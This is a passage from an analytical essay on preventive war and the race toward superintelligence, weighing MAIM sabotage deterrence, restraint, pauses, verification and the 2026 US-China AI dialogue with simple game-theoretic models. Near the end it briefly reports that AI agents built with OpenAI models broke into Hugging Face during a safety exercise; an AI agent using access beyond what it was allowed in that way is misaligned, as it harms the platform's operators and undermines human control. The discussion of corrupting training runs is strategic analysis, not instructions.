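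A third premise is that the owner cannot protect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. If this is right, a state that starts building one gives its rival years of warning and a deadline for acting, which is the closing window described earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to build such defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

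Finally, the threat has to be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make its readiness for sabotage common knowledge, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The RAND researchers think the threat would encourage states to race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack. They also fear that each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence worked because neither could gain from doing so.

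Even a credible threat of sabotage works only if it changes the rival's policy. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China threatened American data centres while also racing ahead itself, the United States would have to choose between continuing at the risk of war and negotiating a slower pace for both countries. MAIM restrains AI development only if Washington prefers to negotiate. On this reading, the threat of sabotage is a way to obtain an agreement, which then faces the usual monitoring problems.

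Hendrycks also answered critics in a later paper with Adam Khoja, quoted by Patell and Guest, which argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This supports the view that a promise of good behaviour is not enough, but it does not answer the RAND objections about intelligence and available targets.

### How reliable sabotage would have to be

A rival must both discover a project and disable it, so its chance of stopping the project is the product of the two probabilities. In the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, a program costing one period's benefits was not worth starting if the rival had at least an 84 percent chance of stopping it. If success would instead let the rising state take everything from the next period on, the larger prize raises that threshold to about 94 percent. A rival that discovers 95 percent of such projects and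 disables 95 percent of those it discovers stops only about 90 percent, so the rising state would still start the program.

The more decisive AI seems, the more a rival wants to stop it, but the harder its owner is to deter. A more expensive project makes the owner easier to deter. If the project costs as much as three periods' benefits, an 81 percent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the owner. The expense of going underground could therefore deter a state as much as the sabotage itself.

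If deterrence fails, the declining state must rely on sabotaging the project repeatedly. Suppose the project would succeed in the next period without interference, and success would again be decisive. The table shows how often sabotage must work for the declining state to prefer it to war, if sabotage costs nothing and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2. The last column gives the chance that the project still succeeds within ten periods if sabotage works exactly that often.

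| Share of benefits that war destroys | Sabotage must work in each period | Chance of success within ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% of the time | 26% |
| 50% | 92% of the time | 56% |
| 90% | 39% of the time | Nearly 100% |

In the last row, the declining state puts up with unreliable sabotage because war would be worse. Nuclear weapons may therefore prevent war while doing almost nothing to stop a rival from making a decisive breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff may postpone superintelligence, and they do not intend it to last for decades. Whether it also reduces the eventual shift in power depends on whether the two states have similar AI when it ends.

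### When the threat of sabotage backfires

MAIM is a form of hassling, and it can backfire in the way Schram described. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they do not have to resort to bombing. If this made American leaders confident that China would respond to a dangerous project with cyberattacks rather than missiles, they would have less reason to hold back.

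Secrecy would avoid this, but a secret ability to sabotage cannot deter a rival either. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But an AI company that blames a failed run on a software error will fix the error and try again. Sabotage can delay a project without being detected, but it can discourage the next one only if the victim knows that somebody caused the failure.

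The attacker may also be unsure whether the sabotage worked. After bombing the Syrian reactor, Israel could see that the building was gone, but a state that corrupts a training run may not know whether the developers noticed and went back to an earlier copy of the model. As after a limited strike on a nuclear program, this doubt shortens the time a suspicious government is willing to wait.

### Restraint and resilience instead of delay

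Some proposals accept that one state may pull ahead and try to make this less frightening. Patell and Guest distinguish the promise of restraint described earlier from preserving a balance of capabilities or not building superintelligence at all. In the models, restraint limits what the rising state demands without lowering p<sub>2</sub>. In Powell's game with a rise from 0.2 to 0.6, the rising state takes 0.48 of the benefits in each later period. If it could bind itself to take no more than about 0.38, its rival would have no reason to attack.

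A public promise is the simplest way for a state to commit itself to restraint. But if the state had a decisive advantage, other governments might be unable to punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from doing so. They therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very hard or impossible for the state to overwhelm its rivals. Another option is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities.

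The main problem with checking such a commitment is that a rival can see whether the United States has kept it only after the United States has the capability, when it is too late for a preventive attack. A limit built into hardware is better in this respect because inspectors could in principle examine it beforehand.

Patell and Guest reject the objection that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. They argue that the United States would benefit, since even a war it was likely to win would do it enormous harm. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. This answer is reasonable as long as American leaders believe a preventive attack is a real possibility, but they have little reason to give anything up if they think one is very unlikely.

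Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. As in the earlier example of a distant shift, such a promise is least credible just before power shifts. Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough and emphasizes resilience most: spreading out and defending AI facilities, protecting power and water systems, and preparing society to keep working through a disruption.

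Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar approach called AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military uses of AI that an adversary might acquire. These countermeasures reduce what the rival's AI can achieve in a war, which makes the shift in power smaller in the models. RAND has also suggested that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes. Governments that came to believe this would have less reason to assume that a country that falls behind will stay behind.

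Rideout's main advantage over MAIM and an agreed pause is that it does not depend on a rival keeping its word. But partial protection may not be enough. In the earlier example, a defence had to cut the rise in the rival's chance of winning by about a third to prevent a war, and nobody can yet test a defence against weapons that do not exist.

### When two states would agree to slow down

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two states each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them will get AGI first. Being first is worth A, and being second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm of c, for example because people lose control of the AI.

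Suppose the other state is being careful. Accelerating then improves a state's prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but causes the harm c. If the other state is accelerating, the harm will come anyway, so it is always better to accelerate too. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did, whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With illustrative values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. The table gives the payoffs when the harm is smaller than this and when it is larger.

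| Choices | Harm of 1 | Harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.6 for that state, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for that state, 2.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

If the harm is 1, each state accelerates regardless of what the other does. If it is 2, neither gains by accelerating alone, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. The states can then reach an agreement, and each mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back.

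The model does not include war as an option, and slowing the race in it does not reduce the danger Fearon and Powell describe, because even if both states are careful, one still gets 10 and the other 2. To remove the motive for a preventive attack, an agreement would have to narrow the gap between first and second place, for instance by sharing the technology or its benefits. This would also weaken the reason to race. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists technology sharing among the rewards that might dissuade a rival from attacking.

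An agreed pause has the same limitation. If both states stop for five years and then resume the race from where they were, the power shift happens five years later and is just as large. The pause helps if, in the meantime, the state behind catches up, both build defences, or they set up inspections that outlast it. With a fixed end date, the declining state also knows how long it has to attack. An open-ended pause is safer if it is unlikely to collapse soon. The declining state can tolerate up to about a 16 percent chance of collapse in each period for a jump from 0.2 to 0.6, but only 3 percent for decisive AI, with f still at 0.2.

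Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep developing AI.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to pace the development of the most advanced systems. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink. China would then have less reason to fear an American breakthrough, but American leaders could become more afraid of being overtaken. NIPP argues that China gains most by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. That objection is strong against a one-sided pause but weaker against an equal and verified one, which would keep the American lead in place.

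American politics is also an obstacle to a pause. VOA reported in November 2026 that President Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Whether anyone could see a violation

Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, and AGI can arrive in any of them. A state that cheats risks ending the agreement, after which both accelerate. Suppose the harm is 1, as in the first column of the table, and neither pace benefits a state more before AGI arrives. Careful development is then worth 6 to each state. Cheating is worth 6.6 if AGI arrives before the other side notices, and 5 if it does not. The agreement therefore holds only if the chance of AGI arriving before the other side notices the cheating is below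 62.5 percent.

If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, the agreement holds when states detect cheating after four rounds but not after five. If the chance is 40 percent, they must detect it after one round. Monitoring that is fast enough while AGI seems distant may become too slow as AGI gets closer.

NIPP doubts that such monitoring can work. It argues that officials wrongly treat AI as a weapon that a treaty could count and cap, when AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over industrial inputs. This is a good argument against counting AI systems, which a state can copy or hide. But chips and data centres are inputs that are large or traceable enough to count. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could find undeclared data centres, and tamper-evident cameras could confirm that declared chips stay in place. These methods would show how much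 computing power a state had, but not how the state was using it.

Inspectors who examine the computing itself may learn secrets useful in a war, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code and report only whether a site is building a dangerous model, though they call the idea speculative. Both states would also have to trust this system, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

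Vaynman and Volpe would instead limit what an agreement has to check. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards separating military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or different hardware. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets or to charge governments more for approved systems. The standards could make military projects easier to see, but would not limit their capabilities. They would also do little about civilian systems that could help build weapons.

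### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that this was the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it AI. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on development.

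Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

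None of these steps slows AI development or changes either state's eventual power. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would also be hard to check from outside, because it concerns procedures inside a command centre. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

The incident channel could still reduce the risk of a war starting by mistake. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A foreign government that suffered a similar intrusion might mistake it for sabotage, particularly if both sides had been threatening sabotage. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be one likely reason to use the channel. But each country would first have to require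 its companies to report such incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.
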